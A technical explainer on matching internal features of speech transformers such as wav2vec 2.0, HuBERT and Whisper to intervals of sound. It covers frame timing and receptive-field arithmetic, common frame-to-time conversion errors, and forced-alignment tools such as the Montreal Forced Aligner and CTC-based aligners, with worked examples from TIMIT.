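# Matching internal features of speech and audio transformers to intervals of sound

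## Frames, features and intervals: what has to be matched

Speech and audio transformers are neural networks that convert a recording into a sequence of vectors, each a list of several hundred numbers, at a rate of about one vector for every 20 milliseconds of sound. Systems for speech recognition and speaker identification use these vectors. Nobody designs the numbers by hand, so researchers search them for features, which are patterns that rise and fall with something a person can name, such as a nasal consonant, a rise in pitch or the start of a word. To name a feature, a researcher has to match its activity inside the network to an interval of the recording, and in audio several intervals could be the right one.

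### One word on its way through the network

*DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus CD-ROM* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993) documents TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 sentences read aloud by 630 American speakers, with start and end times for every word and speech sound. The recordings have 16,000 samples, or single measurements of the sound wave, per second (Linguistic Data Consortium, *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech (MS-WAV version)*, 1993), and the label files give times as sample numbers. In one example, a woman reads "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". The word "she" runs from sample 7,470 to sample 11,362, which is 0.467 to 0.710 seconds, or 243 milliseconds. The "sh" takes up the first 148 milliseconds and the vowel the other 95.

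That makes 3,892 samples for one short word. A transformer relates every position in its input to every other, so sequences this long would take a lot of computation, and a front end shortens them first. In wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, the front end is a stack of seven convolutional layers that slide over the raw wave, computing the same small weighted sums at every position. Whisper starts instead from a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. In it, the "sh" appears as a patch of high-frequency noise and the vowel as a few horizontal bars. Two convolutional layers then shorten the table along its time axis.

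In both designs, the encoder produces a sequence of vectors. Each position in that sequence is a frame, and each frame starts 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds, after the one before. If we number the frames from 0 and assign each one the 320 samples up to the start of the next, "she" overlaps thirteen frames, 23 to 35. Ten of them lie inside a single speech sound. Of the other three, frame 23 contains the change from silence to "sh", frame 30 contains the change from "sh" to the vowel, and frame 35 contains the change from the vowel to the "h" of "had".

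The frames then pass through the transformer layers, of which there are 12 in the base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and between 4 and 32 in the Whisper encoder, depending on the model's size. Each layer computes a new vector for every frame, partly by self-attention, which takes a weighted mix of the vectors of all frames. The new vector for frame 30 can therefore include information from frame 10 or frame 120. The layers don't change the number or order of the frames, so frame 30 corresponds to the same time in the audio at every layer, even though its vector may contain information from anywhere in the sentence.

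### What the four models learned to do

Three of the models learned from sound alone, by filling in gaps. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, hid about half of the frames from the transformer. For each hidden frame, the network had to pick a simplified version of the true sound vector from a set that also held 100 wrong ones, drawn from other hidden frames of the same utterance. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, first used a clustering algorithm to sort all frames into groups, then trained the network to predict the group number of each hidden frame. They clustered simple spectral measurements into 100 groups for the first round of training, and vectors from inside the first-round model into 500 groups for the second.

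*WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps HuBERT's task but mixes noise or a second voice into some of the recordings. The network still has to predict the group numbers of the original speech.

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet to predict the transcripts. Its encoder turns 30 seconds of sound into 1,500 frames, and its decoder writes the words. Only the encoder has one vector per time slot, so it is the half that matters for questions about when something happens.

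These training tasks matter for matching because they may lead a frame to hold information about its neighbours. A network can fill in a hidden frame only from the frames around it, and neighbouring speech sounds affect each other because the tongue and lips are already moving towards the next sound. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) suggests this explanation but leaves the proof to later work.

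### Phones, phonemes and what responds to them

A phone is a single speech sound as a particular speaker uttered it, with a start and an end in the recording. A phoneme is a category of sounds that distinguishes one word from another in a language. In the TIMIT sentence, "water" has the phoneme /t/ in the middle, but the speaker pronounces it as a quick tap of the tongue lasting 35 milliseconds. The label for this tap is "dx", and the Linguistic Data Consortium's symbol key lists the same sound in the middle of "muddy". From this example alone, we can't tell whether a feature active at that moment tracks the phone or the phoneme.

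In "had your", the speaker runs the end of one word into the beginning of the next and produces the first consonant of "joke", which TIMIT writes "jh". In the word labels, that consonant belongs to both words, with "your" beginning at sample 15,420 and "had" ending at 16,000.

The simplest feature of the network to examine is a neuron, a single unit in a layer that outputs one number per frame. Sometimes a neuron has a clear meaning. In *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, Sadov examined a layer about halfway up the encoder of the smallest Whisper model and found that its first neuron activated most strongly on "m". The neuron's most negative values also fell on "m", which conflicts with reading a high value as the presence of "m" and a low value as its absence. Another neuron peaked on "j" and responded more weakly to "sh", "tr", "s", "ch" and "dr". Sadov thought this neuron might still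 have one meaning, with its values reflecting varying certainty, since the sounds are similar, but its negative values gave further reason for doubt.

For this reason many researchers look for directions rather than neurons. A direction is a fixed set of weights used to add up the numbers in a frame's vector into a single value. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained on the vectors of the first, that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each vector as a sum of only a few of them. Each entry has its own activation trace, with one value per frame, and "feature" here usually means such an entry. Sadov's smallest dictionary had 200 entries, many of which covered several similar sounds. Among the entries he checked, one responded to "m", another to "ch" and "sh", and another to the boundary between words, even where the speaker left no silence.

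To use a probe, a researcher first chooses a label, then trains a small classifier to predict it from the frames while the speech model stays frozen. If the classifier succeeds on new recordings, the vectors contained information about the label. For example, *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) trained probes with one hidden layer of 256 units on frames from HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, with TIMIT's phone labels as targets.

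Frames must be matched to labels before a probe can be trained. An SAE trains without labels, and a researcher does the matching afterwards by looking at where an entry was active and trying to identify what was happening in the sound.

### Four intervals for one active frame

In a text transformer, position 50 holds one token, a word or piece of a word with a visible beginning and end. Its vector picks up context in the higher layers, as an audio frame's does, but the stretch of text it covers is clear. It is less clear which stretch of sound "frame 50 is active" refers to. Frame 50 of the TIMIT sentence begins at sample 16,000, exactly one second in. A phone boundary happens to fall on the same sample, where the "jh" ends and the r-coloured vowel of "your", written "axr", begins.

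A frame can be matched to four intervals of sound. The first is its slot on the 20-millisecond grid, where a plot would draw the activation. The second is its receptive field, the stretch of sound that can reach it through the front end alone, which is slightly longer, at 25 milliseconds in wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. The third is its effective context, the stretch that measurably changes the frame's vector after the transformer layers. *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (Meng, Goldwater and Tang, 2025) puts this at about two seconds on either side for HuBERT, with the influence falling off steeply away from the centre. The fourth is the labelled phone or word that contains the frame, which a phonetician or an alignment program marked without reference to the network.

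| Interval for frame 50 | Samples | Seconds | Sound inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot on the grid | 16,000–16,320 | 1.000–1.020 | About the first fifth of the vowel in "your" |
| Receptive field | 16,000–16,400 | 1.000–1.025 | The same, and 5 ms more |
| Effective context (HuBERT) | 0 to about 48,000 | 0 to about 3.0 | "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water" |
| Labelled phone | 16,000–17,503 | 1.000–1.094 | The whole vowel |
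| Labelled word | 15,420–17,503 | 0.964–1.094 | "Your", including the "jh" it shares with "had" |

The shortest of these is 20 milliseconds long and the longest is about three seconds. The longest would start a second earlier if the recording began early enough.

Most researchers try the labelled phone first because it comes with a name, but it can mislead badly. Choi and colleagues found that a single frame carries information about the previous, current and next phones, in directions nearly at right angles to one another. One of the properties they tested was stridency, the harsh hiss of "s", "sh" and "jh", so a direction can mean "the phone before this one was strident". In the TIMIT sentence, an SAE entry that picked up exactly that direction would be active on the vowel of "she", the vowel of "your", the vowel of "suit", the last vowel of "greasy" and the short silence after "wash".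 A researcher who listed the labelled phones would see four vowels out of five, three of them made with the tongue high in the mouth, and might well label the entry "high vowels", even though it responds to the stridency of the previous phone and has nothing to do with vowels.

The word "greasy" in this sentence can reveal the error, because the labels give it the same vowel twice, once after "r" and once after "z". A feature for the vowel should be active both times, and a feature for a preceding hiss only the second time. The general remedy is to compare many recordings in which the labelled phone stays the same and its neighbours change.

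Relying on the receptive field leads to a different mistake. Suppose a HuBERT feature for "sh" switches on at frame 22, one frame before the word begins. The front end gives that frame only samples 7,040 to 7,440, and the labelled "sh" starts at 7,470. The transformer layers have probably carried information back from later frames, but anyone who assumed that a frame describes only its own 25 milliseconds would conclude that the feature also responds to silence. Or the label may be a little late, since the gap is 30 samples, less than two milliseconds, and phone boundaries are rarely that exact.

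Using the whole effective context avoids both errors but loses nearly all precision, because it covers everywhere a cause could lie. For frame 50, that includes nine of the sentence's eleven words, and a listener who heard the full three seconds would describe the sentence. The figure is also an average over many frames of one model, so a particular feature may depend on much less.

Some features do not match any labelled interval. Sadov's dictionary entry, for example, responded to a word boundary, which is an instant with no duration, and every frame near it belongs to a word on one side or the other. It is sensible to match such a feature to a point in time with a tolerance around it. Tanibata and colleagues scored their boundary probe this way, counting a predicted boundary as correct if it fell within one frame (20 milliseconds) of the labelled one.

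## How the front end turns sound into frames

If a researcher places a frame at the wrong time, that error alone can use up a tolerance of one frame. The correct time can be calculated from the sizes of the front end's layers. wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper both produce a frame every 20 milliseconds, but frame 50 has a different centre in each model and covers a different amount of sound.

### Seven layers over the raw wave

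A convolutional layer's kernel width is the number of neighbouring input values it combines into one output, and its stride is the number of input values it moves forward before computing the next output. Baevski and colleagues built the front end of wav2vec 2.0 from seven convolutional layers, with kernel widths of 10, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, and strides of 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2. HuBERT and WavLM have the same front end.

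The first layer combines 10 samples and then moves forward by 5. The second combines three outputs of the first, which start 5 samples apart, so it covers 10 + 2 × 5 = 20 samples. It moves forward by two of those outputs, or 10 samples. For any stack of layers with kernel widths k₁, k₂, … and strides s₁, s₂, …, the total stride S and the receptive field R are:

S = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × …

R = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1) × s₁ + (k₃ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ + …

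Each layer adds its kernel width minus one, multiplied by all the strides before it.

| Layer | Kernel width | Stride | Samples between outputs | Samples behind one output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 80 | 160 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 160 | 240 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 320 | 400 |

At 16,000 samples per second, 320 samples last 20 milliseconds and 400 samples last 25 milliseconds. Frame n, counting from 0, starts at sample 320n and covers 400 samples. Its centre is 12.5 milliseconds after its start. Neighbouring frames share 80 samples, or 5 milliseconds.

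A run of m frames therefore covers 20m + 5 milliseconds. This matches the report by Baevski and colleagues that the stretches they hid during training averaged 14.7 frames, or 299 milliseconds. Multiplying 14.7 by 20 gives 294, and the other 5 milliseconds are the part of the last frame that extends past its 20-millisecond slot.

The front end adds no padding at either end of the recording. It starts at sample 0 and stops when fewer than 400 samples remain, so a clip of N samples yields (N − 400) / 320 + 1 frames, rounded down. One second of sound, or 16,000 samples, therefore yields 49 frames, whereas padded layers would have produced 50. The last frame ends at sample 15,760, which leaves the final 15 milliseconds of the clip outside every receptive field. SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit, also builds its version of this front end without padding.

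### Whisper's windows and its 30 seconds

Radford and colleagues compute Whisper's spectrogram on 25-millisecond windows, one every 10 milliseconds, and each window becomes one column of 80 numbers. The spectrogram then passes through two convolutional layers with a kernel width of 3, the first with a stride of 1 and the second with a stride of 2.

For timing, the spectrogram works like a layer with a kernel width of 400 samples and a stride of 160, so the same formulas apply. The total stride is 160 × 1 × 2 = 320 samples, which is again 20 milliseconds. Each frame draws on five columns of the spectrogram, giving a receptive field of 1 + 399 + 2 × 160 + 2 × 160 = 1,040 samples, or 65 milliseconds.

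The position of those 1,040 samples also depends on padding. The code that OpenAI (2022) released computes the spectrogram with a standard PyTorch routine on its default setting, which centres column m on sample 160m. The routine fills the missing half of the first window with a mirror image of the recording's opening samples. Both convolutional layers also add one empty position at each end, as shown in the copy of the model code on Mintlify, a documentation site. With this padding, frame n's five columns are centred on column 2n, so the frame is centred on sample 320n and extends 520 samples in each direction. Many researchers run Whisper through Hugging Face's library instead. Its *feature extraction whisper* module imitates the same PyTorch routine with the same window and step, so the same arithmetic applies.

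The 65 milliseconds are an upper limit. OpenAI's code multiplies each window by a bell-shaped curve that falls to zero at both edges and exceeds one half only over the middle 200 samples. If we count only samples with at least half weight in some column, the field shrinks to 840 samples, or 52.5 milliseconds.

Whisper blurs short events more than wav2vec 2.0 does. A click lasting a single sample falls in the receptive field of one wav2vec 2.0 frame, or two if it lands where their fields overlap. In Whisper, it falls in the receptive fields of three or four frames. A Whisper feature that responds to clicks could therefore stay active for 60 or 80 milliseconds, even without self-attention spreading information between frames.

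Whisper requires an input of exactly 30 seconds, or 480,000 samples. OpenAI's code cuts longer recordings and pads shorter ones with zeros at the end. Centred windows give 3,001 spectrogram columns, and the code drops the last one. The second convolutional layer then halves the remaining 3,000 to 1,500 frames. wav2vec 2.0 turns the same 30 seconds into 1,499 frames, so a script that compares the two models frame by frame has to handle arrays of different lengths.

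With a one-second clip, only frames 0 to 51 have any of the sound in their receptive fields. The other 1,448 frames contain only padding, but they still take part in self-attention. A reply to sahuamrit in the Hugging Face forum thread *Issues with Whisper Encoder* explains that OpenAI trained the model without an attention mask, which is normally used to exclude padding. Researchers therefore have to run the encoder on the full 30 seconds and discard the padding frames afterwards. Otherwise, 97 per cent of the frames used to train an SAE on one-second clips would be padding.

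### Frame 50 in both models

| | wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Samples behind frame 50 | 16,000–16,400 | 15,480–16,520 |
| The same in seconds | 1.000–1.025 | 0.9675–1.0325 |
| Centre of frame 50 | 1.0125 s | 1.000 s |
| Centre of frame n | 0.020n + 0.0125 s | 0.020n s |
| Frame nearest to time t | (t − 0.0125) / 0.020, rounded | t / 0.020, rounded |

The centres of frame 50 in wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper differ by 12.5 milliseconds. In the TIMIT sentence, sample 16,000 is the boundary between the "jh" and the vowel of "your". Frame 50 of wav2vec 2.0 draws only on the vowel, whereas frame 50 of Whisper draws equally on the vowel and the consonant. If a researcher labels frame 50 as the vowel in both models, the probe for Whisper receives an example that is half consonant.

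The slots used earlier assign samples 320n to 320n + 320 to frame n. They suit wav2vec 2.0 well because the middle of each slot is only 2.5 milliseconds from the middle of the frame's receptive field. For Whisper, the slots should start 10 milliseconds earlier.

This matters more for some research questions than for others. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) studied words such as "test" in African American English, where speakers often drop the final consonant. They converted the label times to frame numbers at 20 milliseconds per frame for both models, then averaged the frames in each consonant cluster, about five for a short one.

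Suppose such a cluster lasts 100 milliseconds and begins exactly where a slot begins. The five wav2vec 2.0 frames cover the cluster and the 5 milliseconds after it. The five Whisper frames start 32.5 milliseconds before the cluster, in the preceding vowel, and end 12.5 milliseconds after it. Averaging the five frames dilutes these edges, and Mojarad and Tang were testing whether a probe could detect the missing consonant at all, so the shift probably changes their results little. It would matter a great deal in a study of which model responds to a boundary first. If that study used the same 20-millisecond rule for both models, wav2vec 2.0 would appear to be 12.5 milliseconds ahead only because the two front ends pad their input differently.

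Pitch labels raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Tanibata and colleagues had a reference pitch value for every 10 milliseconds and gave each frame the nearest one. For frame 50 of HuBERT, the nearest value is at 1.000 seconds if we measure from the frame's start and at 1.010 seconds if we measure from its centre.

### Common errors in converting frames to times

Frames in wav2vec 2.0 start 20 milliseconds apart, so the last frame of a one-second clip, number 48 counting from 0, starts at 960 milliseconds. Dividing the length of the clip by the number of frames instead gives a spacing of 1,000 / 49, or about 20.4 milliseconds. This places the start of frame 48 at 979.6 milliseconds, almost a full frame late.

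The error at the last frame stays about the same however long the clip is. Ten seconds of sound give 499 frames, or 20.04 milliseconds per frame, and the last frame again comes out about 20 milliseconds late. The final error is between about 5 and 25 milliseconds, depending on how many samples are left over. A constant correction can't remove the error, because it builds up steadily from zero over the clip. It would make a feature that marks the end of speech seem to lag behind the sound, but not one that marks the beginning.

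A worse mistake is to take 49 frames per second as the true rate. Baevski and colleagues give the output frequency as 49 Hz, but that is the number of frames in a one-second clip, and the frames advance at 50 per second. The base model was trained on clips of about 15.6 seconds, which have 781 frames each. The last frame starts at 15.600 seconds, but a rate of 49 frames per second would place it at 15.918. That error of about 318 milliseconds is longer than the word "she" in the TIMIT sentence.

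In Whisper, dividing the audio's length by the number of frames gives the correct time per frame only if the length includes padding. Thirty seconds over 1,500 frames is exactly 20 milliseconds, but using the unpadded length of a three-second clip gives 2 milliseconds, which is wrong. The safest method for either model is to ignore the clip's length and use the stride. expertspec's *Source code for expert.data.annotation.transcribe*, which finds times for Whisper's words, does this by doubling the spectrogram's step of 160 samples and dividing by 16,000 to get 0.02 seconds.

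The stride is set in samples, so it equals 20 milliseconds only at 16,000 samples per second. OpenAI's function for loading files converts every recording to that rate, but a researcher who passes an array of numbers directly to a model has to convert it first. Without the conversion, a telephone recording with 8,000 samples per second would advance by 40 milliseconds per frame, and every pitch would be twice as high in the model's input.

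Recordings longer than 30 seconds need one more correction in Whisper, because frame numbers restart from 0 in each window. If a window begins at w seconds, the centre of frame n is at w + 0.020n seconds. A script has to store each window's starting time, because windows don't always begin at multiples of 30 seconds. When a stretch of transcript runs past the end of a window, Radford and colleagues start the next window where that stretch began.

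### How distant sound enters before self-attention

Choi and colleagues compare the convolutional front end to a spectrogram because each frame's short receptive field ties it to one region of the recording. This description is almost true of wav2vec 2.0, but sound from elsewhere in the clip affects a frame in two ways before the first self-attention layer.

Baevski and colleagues usually rescale the raw wave to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. For the models they trained on LibriSpeech (960 hours of read audiobooks), including the released base model, they instead normalised the output of the first convolutional layer. PyTorch's *torchaudio.models.wav2vec2_model* describes the corresponding setting, "group_norm", as a single normalisation in the first convolution block, and PyTorch's configuration of the base model uses it.

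Each of the layer's 512 channels produces a series of numbers over time. The normalisation subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over the whole clip. If a door slams in the last second, the standard deviation of some channels goes up, and their values in the first second shrink.

Means and standard deviations can reflect a clip's loudness, its background noise and perhaps the speaker's voice. They don't depend on the order of events, so they carry no information about when a neighbouring phone occurs. Cutting the clip differently can change these statistics, which changes a frame's vector even if the frame's own 25 milliseconds of sound stay the same. Padding clips with zeros to equal length has a similar effect, because the zeros are included in the same averages.

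The other way is through the position embedding, which gives the transformer information about the order of the frames. In wav2vec 2.0 this is another convolutional layer, with a kernel 128 frames wide. For each frame, it computes a weighted sum of about 64 frames on either side, and the model adds the result to that frame before the first transformer layer. By the formula for a run of frames, 128 frames cover 20 × 128 + 5 = 2,565 milliseconds, about a hundred times the receptive field of a single frame.

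Baevski and colleagues intended the position-embedding layer to encode relative position, but it computes its output from the frames' contents, so it may also carry over some of the sound. Finding out how much requires measurements on the trained model. Until those are made, a researcher who wants vectors that each depend on only 25 milliseconds of sound, apart from the effect of normalisation, should take them from the last convolutional layer before the position embedding. The input to the first transformer layer, which some software labels layer 0, already includes that embedding.

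Whisper's position embedding adds a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each frame, and the pattern doesn't depend on the audio. Frame 50 gets the same pattern in every recording, so a feature could respond to the beginning of the 30-second window whatever the sound is. To test for this, a researcher can put a second of silence before the speech and check whether the activity moves 50 frames later along with the words.

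Whisper has a small equivalent of whole-clip normalisation. OpenAI's code takes the logarithm of the energy in every cell of the spectrogram, finds the largest value, and sets a floor eight powers of ten below it. Cells below the floor are raised to it, and the rest don't change. One loud bang can therefore raise the quietest cells anywhere in the 30-second window, and it usually also sets the value that represents silence in the padding.

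### Patches of time and frequency

Many models for general sound, such as music or street noise, use a different grid. An audio spectrogram transformer treats the spectrogram as a picture and cuts it into rectangles, or patches, each covering a stretch of time and a band of frequencies. Each patch becomes one position in the sequence, so several positions cover the same stretch of time.

To convert a patch's position in the sequence to a time, a researcher needs to know the order in which the model numbers the patches. For example, a ten-second spectrogram with a column every 10 milliseconds and 128 frequency bands can be cut into non-overlapping patches of 16 columns by 16 bands. This gives 62 full time slots with 8 patches in each, or 496 patches. If the model numbers them from zero, slot by slot, patch 50 is in the seventh slot, which starts at 0.96 seconds. If it numbers them band by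 band, patch 50 is in the fifty-first slot, which starts at 8 seconds.

Patches advance in steps of 160 milliseconds, and with 25-millisecond windows each one covers 175 milliseconds. This is too coarse for phones, but a patch's position also indicates frequency, unlike a speech frame's position. An active patch high in the spectrogram can indicate a hiss while another patch in the same time slot responds to a hum.

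Much of the research on these models does not address time. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, examined a model of this family with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. They counted how often each neuron was active on clips of a given class and looked for neurons that were more active on a few classes than on the rest. The neurons they found for train recordings overlapped more with those for wind than with those for trains in a second dataset, and they suggest that the train recordings contain wind noise. A label for the whole clip can't confirm this, but if each activation had a time, a researcher could listen for wind at those moments.

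### What a slower frame rate loses

Some audio language models, which pass an encoder's output to a text model, pool the frames again, shortening the sequence to one vector per 40 or 80 milliseconds. By the same formulas, averaging Whisper's frames in pairs doubles the stride to 640 samples and increases the receptive field to 1,360 samples, or 85 milliseconds. Averaging them in groups of four gives a stride of 1,280 samples and a receptive field of 2,000 samples, or 125 milliseconds.

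Pooling also shifts the frame centres. The average of several frames is centred midway between the first and the last, so pooled frame m is centred at 40m + 10 milliseconds when frames are pooled in pairs and at 80m + 30 milliseconds when they are pooled in fours. For groups of four, multiplying the index by 80 milliseconds would place every event 30 milliseconds too early.

A 65-millisecond phone illustrates what these rates mean for speech. It is longer than the 35-millisecond tap in "water" and shorter than the 95-millisecond vowel of "she", both in the TIMIT sentence. The table gives the number of frames whose centres fall inside a sound. This number depends on where the sound begins.

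| Time between frames | Receptive field | 35 ms tap | 65 ms phone | 148 ms "sh" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms (wav2vec 2.0) | 25 ms | 1–2 | 3–4 | 7–8 |
| 20 ms (Whisper) | 65 ms | 1–2 | 3–4 | 7–8 |
| 40 ms (pairs of Whisper frames) | 85 ms | 0–1 | 1–2 | 3–4 |
| 80 ms (groups of four) | 125 ms | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1–2 |
| 160 ms (patches in the example) | 175 ms | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |

With one frame every 20 milliseconds, the 65-millisecond phone has at least three frames, so an activation trace can show whether a feature is active at the phone's beginning, middle or end. In wav2vec 2.0, at least two frames have receptive fields entirely inside the phone. In Whisper, each frame's receptive field is also 65 milliseconds long, so every frame includes a little of a neighbouring sound unless its receptive field lines up exactly with the phone.

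With frames 40 milliseconds apart, a trace can still show that the phone occurred but not how the activity developed during it. At 80 milliseconds, about one in five such phones contains no frame centre, and two neighbouring phones may share a frame. Even if a feature switched perfectly at every boundary, its trace would only place the boundary somewhere between two frame centres. An estimate at the midpoint can be off by up to 10 milliseconds at the fastest frame rate, 20 at the middle one and 40 at the slowest. Alignment programs add their own rounding error.

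These limits apply to the positions of frames in time, but a single vector may still hold finer detail. An 80-millisecond vector can encode that a tap occurred, and even that it came before a vowel, if the model has learned to represent the order. Plain averaging makes this harder because the average of two frames is the same in either order. A layer that concatenates the frames and applies separate weights to each can preserve their order. A probe could then recover the order from the vector, although a plot of the feature over time would show only one point for those 80 milliseconds.

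Differences in frame size can also distort comparisons with a simple baseline. Choi and colleagues compared their three speech models with spectrograms made from windows of 2,048 samples, 512 samples apart. At TIMIT's sampling rate, each window covers 128 milliseconds and a new one starts every 32 milliseconds, so a 65-millisecond phone fills about half of a window. The models' shorter windows may therefore explain part of their advantage over the spectrogram on single frames. A spectrogram with 25-millisecond windows every 20 milliseconds would remove that difference.

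## Forced alignment: where the time-stamped labels come from

Once a researcher knows which stretch of sound a frame covers, the frame still needs a label with a start and end time. Marking these by hand is slow. Kelley, Perry and Tucker (2023), in *The Mason-Alberta Phonetic Segmenter*, cite a textbook estimate of 400 hours of work for one hour of speech. Most researchers therefore use forced alignment, in which a program takes a recording and its transcript and computes when each word and phone occurs. These times are estimates, and even the best programs are off by about half a frame on average.

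### How the Montreal Forced Aligner finds a boundary

The Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA), first released in 2016, is the most widely used of these programs. *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues, 2026) describes its third version. To align the word "she", MFA first looks it up in a pronunciation dictionary, which lists the phones "sh" and "iy" (the vowel). If the dictionary lacks a word, another model predicts its phones from its spelling.

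MFA then cuts the recording into windows that are 25 milliseconds long and start every 10 milliseconds, as in Whisper's spectrogram. It summarises the spectrum of each window in 39 numbers (for both points, see Rousso, Cohen and colleagues, 2024, *Tradition or Innovation*).

The acoustic model, a hidden Markov model, estimates how well each window fits each phone. It treats a phone as a chain of three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. Each state has a probability distribution over the 39 numbers, built from a sum of bell curves. The states depend on the neighbouring phones, so "sh" before "iy" can have different states from "sh" before another vowel.

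Finally, MFA looks for the best path through the states. A path assigns every window to one state, in the order of the transcript and without skipping any. With xₜ for the numbers of window t and sₜ for its state, the score of a path is:

score = sum over all windows t of [ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) ]

The first term measures how well the window fits the state, and the second measures how likely the model is to stay in a state or move on. The Viterbi algorithm finds the highest-scoring path without trying every path. Kelley and colleagues explain that the alignment is "forced" because the path has to match the given transcript, even if other phones would fit the sound better.

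Suppose a very short "she" fills eight windows. For each window, we take the log-probability under the "sh" model minus the log-probability under the vowel model, and get 4, 3, 4, −1, 2, −3, −4 and −2. Positive numbers favour "sh". If we ignore the second term of the score and the differences between a phone's three states, the best boundary is where the running total is highest. The totals are 4, 7, 11, 10, 12, 9, 5 and 3, so the boundary goes after the fifth window. The fourth window fits the vowel better but is still labelled "sh", because "sh" can't return once the vowel has begun, and the fifth window favours "sh" by 2 while the fourth favours the vowel by only 1.

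Because the windows are 10 milliseconds apart, every boundary falls on a 10-millisecond grid. A phone has three states and each lasts at least one window, so no phone can be shorter than 30 milliseconds. The 35-millisecond tap in TIMIT's "water" is just long enough, but MFA would have to extend a 20-millisecond tap into its neighbours.

The Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA) can learn its acoustic model from recordings and transcripts alone. It aligns the data with its current model, re-estimates the model from that alignment, and repeats. Its *User Guide* lists four stages: one model per phone, then models that account for the neighbouring phones, then a transformation that makes the phones easier to tell apart, and then an adjustment for each speaker. For English, McAuliffe and colleagues offer a model that uses the older ARPAbet phone symbols and was trained on 982 hours of audiobooks, and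 a "Global English" model trained on about 3,500 hours from several countries.

### Times from neural recognisers

Neural speech recognisers can also produce word times, although they are usually trained for a different goal. MMS (Massively Multilingual Speech) builds on wav2vec 2.0 and recognises speech in 1,107 languages. WhisperX transcribes a recording with Whisper, then uses a separate wav2vec 2.0 model to find when each word is spoken. In both cases, the model that supplies the times was trained to output letters with connectionist temporal classification (CTC).

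A CTC model gives every frame a probability for each letter and for one extra symbol, the blank. To read off the text, a program merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. The thirteen frames of "she" could contain one "s", one "h", one "e" and ten blanks, or four of each letter and one blank, and both would spell "she". Training raises the combined probability of all the sequences that spell the transcript, so it doesn't penalise a letter for coming early or late.

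The blank also has an advantage before training begins. With a single letter and ten frames, there are 55 possible sequences, and averaged over all of them, the letter takes up four frames and the blank six. After training, the imbalance is usually much greater. *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?* (2021) gives the example of 49 blanks, one frame of the letter, and 50 more blanks. *Segmentation-free Goodness of Pronunciation* (2025), a paper on scoring learners' pronunciation, warns that forced alignment with such a model can distort the match between sound and symbols.

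Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, measured the distortion on 11,025 words of TIMIT with an MMS model. In the median word, 67 per cent of the frames between the human-marked start and end were labelled blank. The first letter came a median of 33 milliseconds after the human-marked start, and the last letter ended 26 milliseconds before the human-marked end, so a program that uses these letters as the word's edges will start the word late and end it early.

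The delay in a word's labeled start depends on its first sound. Words that began with a burst, the sharp release of a consonant such as "t", were marked 6 milliseconds late. Words that began with the silent closure before a burst were marked 54 milliseconds late. TIMIT counts the closure as part of the consonant, which explains some of the delay, but words starting with a vowel were also marked 33 milliseconds late. MFA marked the start of words beginning with a closure only 4 milliseconds late.

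Whisper derives word times from its decoder's attention, matching each piece of text to the encoder frames that the decoder weighted most. *FA-Bench* (Chu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that on TIMIT these times were about 150 milliseconds early at both the start and the end of a word. The word durations were right to within 16 milliseconds, so checking them would not reveal the error.

Qwen3-ForcedAligner, described in *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), predicts the times directly. The program inserts placeholders for the start and end times after each word of the transcript, and a language model fills them in after processing the sound and text together. It needs no dictionary or phone set. The times are multiples of 80 milliseconds, the frame spacing of its encoder, so even a perfect prediction would be off by 20 milliseconds on average. Only half of all boundaries lie within 20 milliseconds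 of a multiple of 80.

### Segmented by hand: TIMIT, Buckeye and VoxAngeles

Researchers measure the accuracy of these programs by comparing their output with boundaries that people have placed or corrected. The three 2026 comparisons use different parts of TIMIT, which has about 5.4 hours of read speech. McAuliffe and colleagues aligned recordings of all 630 speakers, Zolkepli used the complete test set, and Chu and colleagues used the smaller core test set. According to DARPA's documentation, the complete test set has 1,344 utterances by 168 speakers, and the core set has 24 speakers.

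The Buckeye corpus contains about 300,000 words from interviews with forty people from Columbus, Ohio. Pitt, Johnson and colleagues (2005) built it to study how pronunciation varies in ordinary conversation. An alignment program placed the first boundaries, and trained transcribers corrected them.

Raymond, Pitt and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Transcription Consistency in Spontaneous Speech from the Buckeye Corpus*, tested how well the transcribers agreed. Four of them labelled the same minute of one woman's interview, which contained about 450 phones. Across all pairs of transcribers, 62 per cent of phone boundaries were within 10 milliseconds of each other and 79 per cent within 20, with a mean difference of 17 milliseconds. Pairs gave a phone the same label 76 per cent of the time, but the four almost never agreed on reduced vowels, such as the first one in "about".

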